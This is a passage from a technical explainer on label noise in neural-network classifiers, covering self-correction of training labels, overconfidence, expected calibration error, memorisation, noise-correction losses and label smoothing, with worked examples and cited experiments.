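# Overconfident classifiers that correct their own training labels, and whether calibration helps

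## How a classifier comes to judge its own training labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labeled examples. Some of those labels are wrong, and one common remedy is to use the classifier itself to find them. An engineer trains the network on the original labels, looks for examples where its predictions disagree with the labels, replaces the doubtful labels with predictions, and trains the network again.

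The network assigns a probability to each prediction, and the correction procedure uses these probabilities to identify doubtful labels. An overconfident network's probabilities are too high, so wrong predictions can look reliable. Calibration methods adjust the probabilities to match how often the network is right, so they are an obvious fix to try. But better calibration does not guarantee more accurate labels, so experiments have to test the two separately.

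Each training example comes with an observed label. Its correct label, called the clean label, is usually unknown during training. A dataset has label noise when some observed labels differ from the clean ones.

### Where wrong labels come from

Experts cannot label millions of examples by hand, so dataset builders use cheaper substitutes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two. Builders can pay non-experts through crowdsourcing sites, or they can search for images by keyword and use the keyword as the label for every result. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) adds hand-written rules, such as one that labels any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. Language models are a newer source of both labels and label errors (*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification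 under label noise via empirical likelihood*, 2026).

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how many errors can survive in a heavily used dataset. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of its 50,000 validation labels were wrong. This was a lower bound because people checked only the images that an algorithm had flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used trained annotators to relabel the whole set and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong. They blame minimally trained crowd workers, labels that reflect the search query more than the picture, and classes that few people can tell apart, such as a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". A third of the images show objects from several classes. Even the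 clean label is partly a matter of judgement. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

Training sets collected from the web often have higher error rates. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) lists estimated rates of 8% for a set of animal pictures, 18.4% for one of food, about 20% for the general collection WebVision and 38.5% for Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs from shopping sites. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured human labelling errors directly by having three crowd workers label each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. About 18% of labels were wrong when they used one worker's answer per image, and 9% were wrong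 when they used a majority vote of the three.

The running example is an invented dataset of similar quality. It has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and 2,000 of the images (20%) are mislabeled.

### Three kinds of label noise

A transition matrix describes label noise. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example whose clean label is i has the observed label j. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that the observed label matches the clean one, and each row sums to 1.

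Noise is symmetric if all classes are confused equally. With K classes and an error rate ε, every diagonal entry is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). In the running example, these are 0.8 and 0.2/9 (about 0.022), so of 1,000 cat images, 800 keep the label "cat" and about 22 get each of the other nine labels.

Asymmetric noise makes some labeling errors more likely than others. In Northcutt and colleagues' example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player. Crowd workers in Wei and colleagues' study swapped "truck" and "automobile" about 25 to 30% of the time. Asymmetric noise does more damage than symmetric noise at the same rate, because the wrong labels form a consistent pattern that a network can learn. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a text classifier on 2,818 short messages and deliberately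 corrupted 20% of the labels. Symmetric noise lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Changing each corrupted label to the most similar class lowered it by 7.4 points, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Under instance-dependent noise, the matrix changes from one input to the next. Hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to receive a wrong label, which is why *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) treats this as the more realistic setting. Wei and colleagues found that error rates in their human labels differed between images of the same class. This is a problem for a classifier that checks its own labels, because a blurred image that misled a crowd worker may well mislead the classifier too.

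### Confidence, calibration and how to measure it

For each input a network computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns a classifier's scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability given to the observed label. The loss here is 0.41 if that label is "cat" and 2.41 if it is "bird". If the label is "bird", the next training step raises the probability of "bird" even when the label is wrong, because the loss does not measure whether the label is correct.

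Confidence is the probability a network gives to a label, which is its own top prediction unless another label is specified. A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The network is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

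The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The following is an example of the sum with 1,000 predictions and three bins.

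| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| above 0.9 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

ECE uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Khan and Misri's text classifier had nearly the same ECE with clean training labels (7.0%) as with a tenth of them spoiled (6.4%), but its average confidence went from 6.6 points above its accuracy to 4.6 points below. ECE also doesn't measure ranking quality, which is how well confidence orders right predictions above wrong ones. A network that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.735, its overall accuracy in the table, would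 have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not help separate right predictions from wrong ones.

### What a network learns from noisy labels

The clean posterior is the true probability of each clean label given the input, and the noisy posterior is the true probability of each observed label given the input. Someone correcting labels wants the clean posterior, but training on observed labels teaches the classifier to estimate the noisy one. Patrini and colleagues point out that a network trained with no adjustment for noise becomes a predictor of noisy labels.

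With two classes, 0 and 1, a single line connects them. Let t01 be the rate at which labels flip from 0 to 1, and t10 the rate from 1 to 0. An example has the observed label 1 either because its clean label is 1 and survived, or because its clean label is 0 and flipped. So the noisy posterior of class 1 is (1 − t10) × clean posterior + t01 × (1 − clean posterior), which simplifies to

noisy posterior = (1 − t01 − t10) × clean posterior + t01

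*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) states this relation, assuming that the flip rates do not vary with the input. If both rates are 0.2, a clean posterior of 1 becomes 0.8, 0.9 becomes 0.74, and 0.5 stays the same. The noise moves the probabilities towards 0.5 but does not change which class is more likely. When the rates are unequal, the more likely class can change. With t01 = 0.3 and t10 = 0.1, an input whose clean posterior for class 1 is 0.4 is more likely to belong to class 0, but its noisy posterior is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.54. A network that learned the noisy posterior perfectly would still choose the wrong class for this input, and for every input with a clean posterior between one third and one half.

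With more than two classes, the noisy posterior of class j is the sum, over all classes i, of the transition matrix entry for i and j times the clean posterior of i. If the noise in the running example is symmetric and an image is clearly a cat, its noisy posterior for "cat" is 0.8. A network that gives "cat" exactly 80% is perfectly calibrated against observed labels but 20 points underconfident against clean ones, so an ECE figure is hard to interpret without knowing which labels were used to compute it. Confidence above 80% on such a dataset must have another explanation. The noise may spare easy images, in which case high confidence on them is justified, or the network may have fitted its training labels too closely.

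### The procedure, step by step

Methods differ in detail, but most follow the same loop. At each step some number takes the place of a probability that nobody knows.

1. Train a network on the observed labels. Cross-entropy treats every observed label as certain, including the 2,000 wrong ones in the running example.
2. Read off the network's probabilities for each training example. They stand in for the clean posterior, although training aimed them at the noisy one.
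3. Select examples. Each gets a trust score, a number that estimates how likely its observed label is to be correct; the simplest choice is the probability the network gives to that label. A rule such as "keep everything above 0.9" takes the score at face value.
4. Correct labels. The network's prediction becomes a pseudo-label, either hard (the top class alone, treated as certain) or soft (the whole list of probabilities, treated as the clean posterior).
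5. Retrain on the new labels. The loss handles a replaced label exactly as it handled the original, with no allowance for the chance that the replacement is wrong.
6. Repeat from step 2. The new probabilities now partly reflect the earlier pseudo-labels, which opens the way to confirmation bias, the strengthening of a network's mistakes by training on them.

Theory and evidence from ImageNet both give good reason to expect such a loop to find errors. Zheng and colleagues proved that if a network comes close to the noisy posterior, a label it gives low probability is unlikely to be correct. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of the whole set. The other 39% had a correct label, and replacing it would have added an error. The classifiers had also not trained on these images,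 whereas the network in the loop above judges labels it has already learned from.

Recent methods often merge steps 3 and 4 in one formula, which Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, set out in order to criticise it:

corrected label = λ × observed label + (1 − λ) × pseudo-label

The weight λ is the trust score. If an image has the observed label "cat", a trust score of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat", the corrected label is 0.68 dog and 0.32 cat. Fan and Li object that a low λ is evidence against the observed label only, yet it automatically raises the weight of the pseudo-label, which may be no better. They also tested high trust scores on CIFAR-100N, a 100-class image dataset where crowd workers got about 40% of labels wrong. Among examples with high trust scores, the pseudo-label matched the observed label 99.7% of the time but was correct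 for only 74.7%, so a network's agreement with a label it has trained on is weak evidence that the label is right.

In the running example, suppose the network's average confidence is 97% on the 5,000 predictions it accepts as labels. If 97% of them were correct, 150 would be wrong, but if the accuracy is really 85%, as in the top bin of the table above, 750 are wrong. That is still fewer than the 1,000 errors that 5,000 observed labels picked at random would contain, so an overconfident network can improve a dataset. Lowering the stated confidence to 85% would not by itself remove any of the 750 errors. It helps only if it changes which predictions are accepted, how much weight they get, or what the next network learns from them.

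### Why networks tend to be overconfident

The standard account of overconfidence dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network of an older design, with a 110-layer ResNet, then a modern one, on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They attributed this gap to the way networks minimise the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. Raising the probability of the observed label from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Late in the ResNet's training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% but its loss on test images rose, so its accuracy improved while its probability estimates got worse. Training on a mislabelled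 example likewise raises the network's confidence in the wrong label, and a large network can memorise that label. *h-calibration* (2025), which surveys later work, also lists overfitting among the main suspected causes, along with high confidence on misclassified examples.

Not all newer image models are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three later models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet. This does not make them better calibrated. ConvNeXt, for example, has an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Research on label correction still relies largely on older designs. Fan and Li, for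 instance, ran their diagnostic tests on ResNet and DenseNet models, two families in which earlier studies had reported overconfidence.

Label noise can lower a classifier's confidence. When Khan and Misri trained their text classifier on clean labels, its confidence exceeded its accuracy on clean test items by 6.6 points. With 20% symmetric noise, confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. Average confidence was about 71% and 54% respectively, a little below the ceilings of 80% and 60% that the noisy posterior would impose. The network seems to have roughly learned that posterior in only four passes over the data. Part of the drop may come from temperature scaling, a rescaling of the raw scores after training, which their software fitted on labels with the same share of errors. Longer training worsened calibration. On a clean subset of 143 messages,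 going from 4 passes to 54 raised the ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, while the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

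## How errors in predicted probabilities become wrong labels

If the network in the running example replaces all 10,000 observed labels with its own predictions, 1,500 of the new labels will be wrong, because its accuracy is 85%. Its 97% confidence implies only 300 errors. The table breaks down both totals, assuming that the network is equally accurate on correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

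| | 97% of predictions right | 85% of predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels overwritten with wrong ones | 240 | 1,200 |
| Wrong labels repaired | 1,940 | 1,700 |
| Wrong labels still wrong | 60 | 300 |
| Errors in the new dataset | 300 | 1,500 |

At 85% accuracy, four in five of the remaining errors are on images whose labels were originally correct. An engineer who trusts the 97% figure has little reason to look for these new errors.

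The errors also change in kind, because symmetric noise scatters wrong labels over all classes, whereas a network's own mistakes concentrate on the classes it confuses. Khan and Misri tested something close to this. For their "most similar" wrong labels, they used the wrong option to which classifiers trained on clean data gave the highest probability. At a 20% error rate, those labels reduced accuracy more than twice as much as scattered ones, so 1,500 errors made by the network could do as much harm as the original 2,000. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because they worked out the confusions on their test items.

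It is also optimistic to assume equal accuracy on both groups of images. Khan and Misri had a second language model label their test items as a check. It disagreed with the test label in 33 multiple-choice cases, and in 16 of those it picked the option that the classifiers tended to confuse with that label. When a labeller and a classifier make the same mistake, the wrong prediction matches the wrong label, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

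### When low confidence marks a wrong label

A more careful procedure replaces only the labels to which the network gives a low probability. A theorem by Zheng and colleagues addresses how low the probability should be and how often the rule will flag a correct label. It covers two classes, 0 and 1, and defines the correct label as the class whose clean posterior is above one half. This can differ from the clean label. If 60% of images that look a certain way are cats, "cat" is the correct label for all of them by this definition, although 40% are something else.

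The theorem measures the quality of the network by a single number, e. This is the largest difference, over all inputs, between the network's output for class 1 and the noisy posterior of class 1. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The flip rates t01 and t10 depend only on the class, not on the input.
- Few inputs are close calls. The share of inputs whose clean posterior lies within t of one half is at most C × t^α, for constants C and α and every t up to some limit t0. Statisticians call this the Tsybakov margin condition.
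- The network is good enough that e is at most t0 × (1 − t01 − t10).

The threshold for low confidence is (1 − |t10 − t01|)/2, and the theorem states that

P(the observed label is correct and the network's confidence in it is below the threshold) ≤ C × [O(e)]^α

where O(e) stands for e times a constant that depends on the flip rates.

The proof begins with a perfect network, which outputs exactly the noisy posterior. If an observed label 1 is correct, the clean posterior of class 1 is above one half. Because the two posteriors are linearly related, the noisy posterior of class 1 is then above (1 + t01 − t10)/2. For a correct label 0, the same reasoning gives a confidence of at least (1 + t10 − t01)/2. The threshold is the smaller of these two values, so a perfect network never gives a correct label a confidence below the threshold.

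A real network's estimate of the noisy posterior may be off by up to e. This error can push the estimate for a correct label below the threshold only if the label's true noisy posterior is less than e above the threshold. Label noise shrinks differences in the clean posterior by the factor 1 − t01 − t10, so a distance of e in the noisy posterior corresponds to e/(1 − t01 − t10) in the clean one. Only inputs whose clean posterior is within that distance of one half can be affected, and the margin condition limits their number.

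For example, let t01 = 0.1 and t10 = 0.3. The noisy posterior of class 1 is 0.6 × clean posterior + 0.1, and the threshold is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. With e = 0.06, the network can flag a correct label 1 only if the noisy posterior is below 0.46, which means a clean posterior below 0.6. The inputs at risk are therefore those with a clean posterior between 0.5 and 0.6, a band of width 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. Correct labels of class 0 are safe because the noisy posterior of class 0 is at least 0.6 for their inputs, and an error of 0.06 cannot bring it below 0.4.

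The share of inputs in such a band depends on C and α. Zheng and colleagues estimated C at about 0.58 and α at about 1.27 for artificial data drawn from two overlapping clusters, where they could compute the clean posterior exactly. These values give an upper bound of 0.58 × 0.1^1.27, or about 3% of inputs. This bound is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the constants come from a regression line that runs through the middle of the data points, not above them.

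The threshold protects correct labels but also makes the rule miss wrong ones. In the same example, when an observed label 0 should be 1, a perfect network gives it a confidence of 0.9 − 0.6 × the clean posterior of class 1, which drops below 0.4 only when that posterior exceeds 0.83. The rule misses every such error on inputs with a lower posterior, although flips from 1 to 0 are three times as likely here as flips from 0 to 1.

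Zheng and colleagues also checked the bound on CIFAR-10, using a multiclass version of the theorem. They trained one network on the original labels and treated its outputs as the clean posterior. They used these outputs to measure how often the two most probable classes have similar probabilities, and estimated C at 0.23 and α at 1.04, so the bound grows almost in proportion to e. They then trained a second network on labels with 20% noise and measured the share of labels that were correct, based on the first network's outputs, but received low confidence from the second. This share was close to zero for both symmetric and asymmetric noise.

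This supports the rule on CIFAR-10, but less so the theory behind it. Nobody can measure e on real images, because the noisy posterior is unknown. Zheng and colleagues instead calculated the values of e at which the bound equals the share they had counted, which were 0.06 under symmetric noise and 0.12 under asymmetric noise. Those are the smallest values compatible with the bound, and the network's actual e may have been much larger. The estimate of C may also be wrong, because if the network that stood in for the clean posterior was overconfident, it would make close calls look rarer than they are.

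### What the theorem leaves open

The bound applies to the share of all examples whose labels are correct but flagged. An engineer usually wants to know what share of the flagged labels are correct. If 3% of all examples have correct labels that are flagged, and the rule flags 10% of all examples, then 30% of the flagged labels are correct and replacing them would do harm. If the rule instead flags 30% of all examples, 10% of the flagged labels are correct. The theorem does not determine which case applies.

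A low ECE also does not guarantee a small e, because ECE averages over groups of predictions, whereas e is the worst gap on any input. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to two equally large groups of images, and its predictions match the observed labels for 95% of one group and 65% of the other. The average is 80%, so the ECE is zero, but the gap is 0.15 in both groups. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) addresses this problem in search engines, where predictions with the same confidence can still differ in their risk of being wrong after calibration. A small e does guarantee a low ECE against observed labels on new data, because that ECE cannot exceed e.

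Predictions can also be correct when e is large. Suppose both flip rates are 0.2, so that a clean posterior of 0.9 becomes a noisy posterior of 0.74. A network that outputs 0.99 for this input is off by 0.25. Dividing by 0.6 gives a band of 0.42 on either side of one half, which covers most of the range, so the bound is of little use even though the prediction is correct. A network picks the correct label whenever its output falls on the right side of one half, however inaccurate the probability is.

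With more than two classes, the theorem's threshold is hard to use because it is the minimum, over all inputs, of an expression that involves the unknown clean posterior. If even one input certainly belongs to its observed class, the threshold drops to zero, and no label's confidence can fall below it. In practice, Zheng and colleagues compare the network's confidence in the observed label with its confidence in its top prediction, and choose the cut-off by hand.

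### How memorisation breaks the premise

All of this assumes that the network stays close to the noisy posterior. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) describe two phases of training, in which the network first approaches the noisy posterior and then moves away from it as it fits individual labels. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with noise parameters of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Within 500 passes over the data, the network reproduced nearly all the training labels at every noise level. On the noisy sets, its accuracy on clean test images fell as training went on.

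In the running example, an image that is clearly a cat but has the observed label "dog" has a noisy posterior of about 0.022 for "dog". A network that has memorised the label outputs nearly 1, so e is about 0.98. The theorem for several classes requires e to be at most 0.8 on this dataset, so it no longer applies. Memorisation also breaks the selection rule, because every observed label, right or wrong, now has a confidence near 1 and none falls below the threshold.

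How much damage memorisation does depends on how many similar examples the dataset contains. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) models a group of near-identical images as a single input that appears several times, each time with a separately drawn label. By Liu's definition, a network memorises the input if its outputs match the proportions of those labels, so if two of three labels are "cat", it outputs two thirds for "cat". With many copies, these proportions approach the noisy posterior and memorising them is harmless, but with one copy, the network repeats whatever label it was given. For two classes and an error rate of 20%, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is 20% with one copy, about 10% with three and about 1% with eleven. The network's confidence is therefore least informative for rare kinds of image.

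Liu also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise and plotted the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images at several stages of training. The two distributions overlapped, so a loss threshold could not reliably pick out the wrong labels, and the network memorised a mixture of correct and wrong ones.

Knowing the noise rates may not prevent this. A common remedy, called forward correction, builds the transition matrix into the training loss. The network outputs probabilities for the clean classes, the matrix converts them into probabilities for the observed labels, and the loss is −log of the converted probability of the observed label. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the network outputs the clean posterior. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with the true matrix, which removed any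 estimation error, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 800 passes. Accuracy rose above that of ordinary training early on, then fell until the correction made no difference.

In the running example, 72 of 90 nearly identical cat images have the label "cat", and each of the other nine labels appears on two images. If the network outputs 100% "cat" for all of them, the converted probabilities are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.022 for each other label. The loss is 0.22 on each of the 72 images and 3.81 on each of the other 18, an average of 0.94. With the correction, this true answer is the best single output for all 90 images, because the converted probabilities match the share of each label. But a large network can tell the images apart and lower its loss further by memorising their labels. If it outputs 100% for whatever label each image has, the converted probability of that label is always 0.8 and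 the average loss falls to 0.22.

Forward correction does slow memorisation. Suppose the network gives an image 90% "cat" and 5% "dog", and the observed label is "dog". Ordinary cross-entropy moves the output towards 100% "dog", whereas forward correction moves it towards about 65% "dog", the network's own estimate of the probability that the clean label is "dog" given the observed label. But once the output for "dog" reaches 50%, the target is 97%. Under symmetric noise the target is always above the current output, so training on this image always pushes the output towards "dog", and only similar images with correct labels can push it back.

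Feng and colleagues derive the end state of training for an idealised dataset in which every possible input occurs once, with one randomly drawn label. Under symmetric noise, both kinds of training then reproduce the observed labels with a confidence of 1. The ECE against clean labels therefore equals 1 minus the accuracy, the largest value possible at that accuracy if the network is never underconfident. This result describes training images better than new ones, because the network was not trained on labels for new ones. It is still relevant here because the correction procedure works on training images.

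Their other experiments support memorisation as the cause. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, which limits what the model can memorise, forward correction steadily lowered the ECE and improved it more than accuracy. They then compared this frozen version with a fully trainable one, adding blended training images to both. With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the frozen version reached 82.5% accuracy and the trainable one 68.5%. With 20% noise, the frozen version reached 88.1% and the trainable one 95.6%, so restricting a network lowers accuracy when most labels are right. When they raised the number of labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction approached that of training on a perfectly selected clean subset, as one would expect from Liu's argument about repeated examples.

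### Underconfident and overconfident at once

Label noise can make networks underconfident, as in Khan and Misri's experiments, and it can also make them overconfident in the noisy labels they were trained on. These findings don't conflict, because they describe different stages of training and different groups of images.

A classifier that learns the noisy posterior tends to be underconfident. Olmin and Lindsten studied label noise whose rate can vary between inputs but whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. They proved that if the observed label is more likely to be the clean one than any other, this noise leaves the most probable class unchanged. They also proved that it makes the probabilities less decisive on average, and that these probabilities are not calibrated against clean labels. In an illustration with two classes of points arranged in circles, mislabelling 20%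 of the training points lowered accuracy on clean test points only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but the network became visibly less certain. In the running example, the classifier is 80% confident on clear cat images but always correct, so it is underconfident by 20 points.

Once the network has fully memorised the training labels, it goes from underconfident to overconfident. It predicts the observed label for every training image with 100% confidence, but only 80% of those labels are correct, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The 2,000 mislabelled images account for the entire gap.

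In *ProSelfLC* (2022), Wang, Hua and colleagues observed both underconfidence and overconfidence within single training runs. They trained ResNet-18 and the smaller ShuffleNetV2 on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, and tracked average confidence minus accuracy. Before ResNet-18 began to fit the wrong labels, its confidence was far below its accuracy on clean training images, mislabelled training images and test images. The gap was larger with 40% noise than with 20%. At the end of training, both networks were overconfident on the mislabelled images and still underconfident on the clean ones. On test images, their confidence was close to their accuracy.

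The average gap between confidence and accuracy can be small even when a network makes large errors in opposite directions. Suppose that partway through training, the running example's network assigns 85% probability to the right class on its 8,000 correctly labelled images, and 60% to the wrong observed class on the other 2,000. It is 15 points underconfident on the first group and 60 points overconfident on the second. These errors cancel when weighted by group size, so average confidence equals accuracy at 80%. The ECE would reveal these errors because the two groups fall into different confidence bins, but only if it were computed with clean labels.

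Raising all the probabilities would correct the first group but make the second worse, and lowering them would do the reverse. To adjust each group separately, an engineer would already have to know which labels were wrong.

### The level of confidence and its ranking

Calibration concerns the level of confidence, but selecting examples often needs only the ranking. Two invented classifiers show how far apart these can be.

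The first outputs the class frequencies for every image, which are 10% for each of the ten classes in the running example. It is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but picking the most confident half of its predictions is the same as picking half at random.

The second classifier is right on 8,500 of the 10,000 images, with confidences between 0.99 and 1. Its 1,500 wrong predictions have confidences between 0.95 and 0.99. Its average confidence is about 99% and its accuracy is 85%, so it is badly overconfident. A rule that accepts every prediction above 0.9 accepts all 1,500 errors. Accepting only the 8,000 most confident predictions lets in no errors, because every right prediction ranks above every wrong one. But accepting the top 9,000 would let in 500 errors, and the ranking doesn't show that the limit is 8,500. To set the cut-off well, an engineer also needs an estimate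 of the error rate.

Many calibration methods raise or lower confidences without changing their order. The same 8,000 predictions still rank highest, so selection by rank does not change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes this point about classifiers that may decline to answer. Such a classifier falls short of the ideal partly because it ranks some wrong predictions above right ones, and an adjustment that preserves the order cannot correct that ranking.

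Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number, is a partial exception. It preserves the order of classes within an image, but not always the order of images by confidence. Suppose image A has a score of 1 for its top class, 0 for one rival and very low scores for the rest, while image B has 3.3 for its top class and 0 for each of nine rivals. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, so B ranks higher. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the confidences to 0.62 and 0.37, so A ranks higher. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, experiments have found small gains in selection from this kind of reordering. The paper also cites 2024 results in which other calibration methods consistently made the ranking worse. One was histogram binning, which gives all images in a bin the same confidence and so erases their order.

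### Where the level matters

Which predictions pass a fixed threshold depends directly on the level of the predicted probabilities. A rule that accepts predictions above 0.9 accepted every prediction from the overconfident classifier above. The same rule accepts nothing from a network that has learned the noisy posterior under 20% symmetric noise, because even the clearest image reaches only 0.8. Both classifiers could still rank their predictions perfectly. The threshold in Zheng and colleagues' theorem is also a level, and it changes with the flip rates.

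With soft pseudo-labels, the first network's confidence carries over to the next network, because cross-entropy against a soft label is lowest when the new network reproduces the label's probabilities. If the first network wrongly assigns 97% to "dog" and 3% to "cat" for an image of a cat, the next network learns to output those probabilities for that image. Changing them to 85% and 15% gives the correct class five times as much weight. It also weakens correct pseudo-labels, so the net effect depends on how many pseudo-labels are correct and how many are wrong. With hard pseudo-labels, confidence no longer matters once a prediction has been selected, because "dog" at 97% and "dog" at 85% become the same label.

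Comparing confidence between classes can go wrong even if the ranking within each class is perfect. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) finds that a simple linear classifier is underconfident when its training labels are noisier than the test labels, and that the degree of underconfidence can differ between classes. Suppose 5% of cats are labelled "dog" and 30% of dogs are labelled "cat". A network that has learned the probabilities of these noisy labels gives clear cats 95% confidence and clear dogs 70%. Applying a threshold of 80% to both classes then keeps the clear cats and discards all the dogs, although the predictions for both are right. Taking the most confident half of each class avoids this because it compares confidence only within a class.

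The same problem arises between networks. Suppose one network predicts "dog" with 95% confidence, another predicts "cat" with 85%, and a rule adopts the more confident prediction. If the first network is right 75% of the time at that confidence and the second 85%, the rule favours the less reliable prediction. Each network may rank its own predictions very well, but the rule is reliable only if the same confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in both networks.

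## Training the first classifier with smoothed labels

Label smoothing can limit a classifier's confidence from the start by changing the labels it trains on. An ordinary label puts all the probability on the observed class. Smoothing moves a small part of it to the other classes, so a network that reproduces its labels exactly never becomes fully confident. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that smoothing is so routine in ImageNet training recipes that papers often don't mention it. An engineer who starts from a ready-made recipe may therefore be smoothing labels without having chosen to.

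### The formula and its effect on the loss

A one-hot label is a list with 1 for the observed class and 0 for every other class. With K classes and a smoothing rate a between 0 and 1,

smoothed label = (1 − a) × one-hot label + a/K for each class

With ten classes and a = 0.1, the smoothed label gives the observed class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. With an ordinary label, raising the network's predicted probability for the observed class from 0.91 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.094 to 0.010. With the smoothed label, the same change raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.62 if the other classes share the remainder equally. A confidence penalty also discourages overconfidence, but it acts on the network's outputs instead of its labels.

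### Two opposite expectations

*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) starts from two intuitions about wrong labels. One is that smoothing should help because it limits confidence in any single label. If a cat image in the running example is labelled "dog", a network that memorises the smoothed label assigns only 91% to "dog" and 1% to "cat".

The other is that smoothing should hurt, because it has the same average effect on the labels as extra symmetric noise. In the running example, clear cat images are labelled "cat" 80% of the time. Smoothing at a = 0.1 lowers the average weight on "cat" to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.73, as an error rate of 27% would. But the equivalence holds only for averages. Real label errors fall on particular images, where a network can memorise them, whereas smoothing changes every label in the same way.

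A comparison with backward correction also suggests that smoothing should hurt. Backward correction, a companion to the forward correction described earlier, multiplies the losses for the different classes by the inverse of the transition matrix, so that the result equals the clean-label loss on average. With two classes and an error rate of 20%, the observed class gets a weight of 1.33 and the other class −0.33. Under symmetric noise, this method subtracts a share of the average loss over all classes. Smoothing adds such a share, so it should make the effect of the noise worse.

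### What happened with 20% of labels corrupted

Lukasik and colleagues tested this by replacing 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with randomly chosen classes, and measuring accuracy on clean test images. Smoothing helped on all three. With a = 0.1, a 32-layer ResNet improved from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. Smoothing rates well above 0.2 helped even more on both datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 70.9% to 71.6% at a = 0.2, and at a = 0.6 it fell to 70.6%, slightly below the unsmoothed result.

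Forward correction did better on ImageNet, reaching up to 73.4%. On CIFAR-10 it barely improved on ordinary training at the setting that matches a = 0.1, and backward correction did worse than ordinary training. These versions assumed symmetric noise and used a hand-tuned rate. When Lukasik and colleagues instead estimated the transition matrix from a trained network, a step that smoothing doesn't need, forward correction reached only 57.3% on CIFAR-100.

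For label correction, the predictions on the training images matter more than test accuracy. These are the CIFAR-100 results for the 32-layer network.

| | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training images, predicted correctly | 86.75% | 87.99% | 88.27% |
| Mislabelled training images, predicted correctly | 39.92% | 48.58% | 53.01% |
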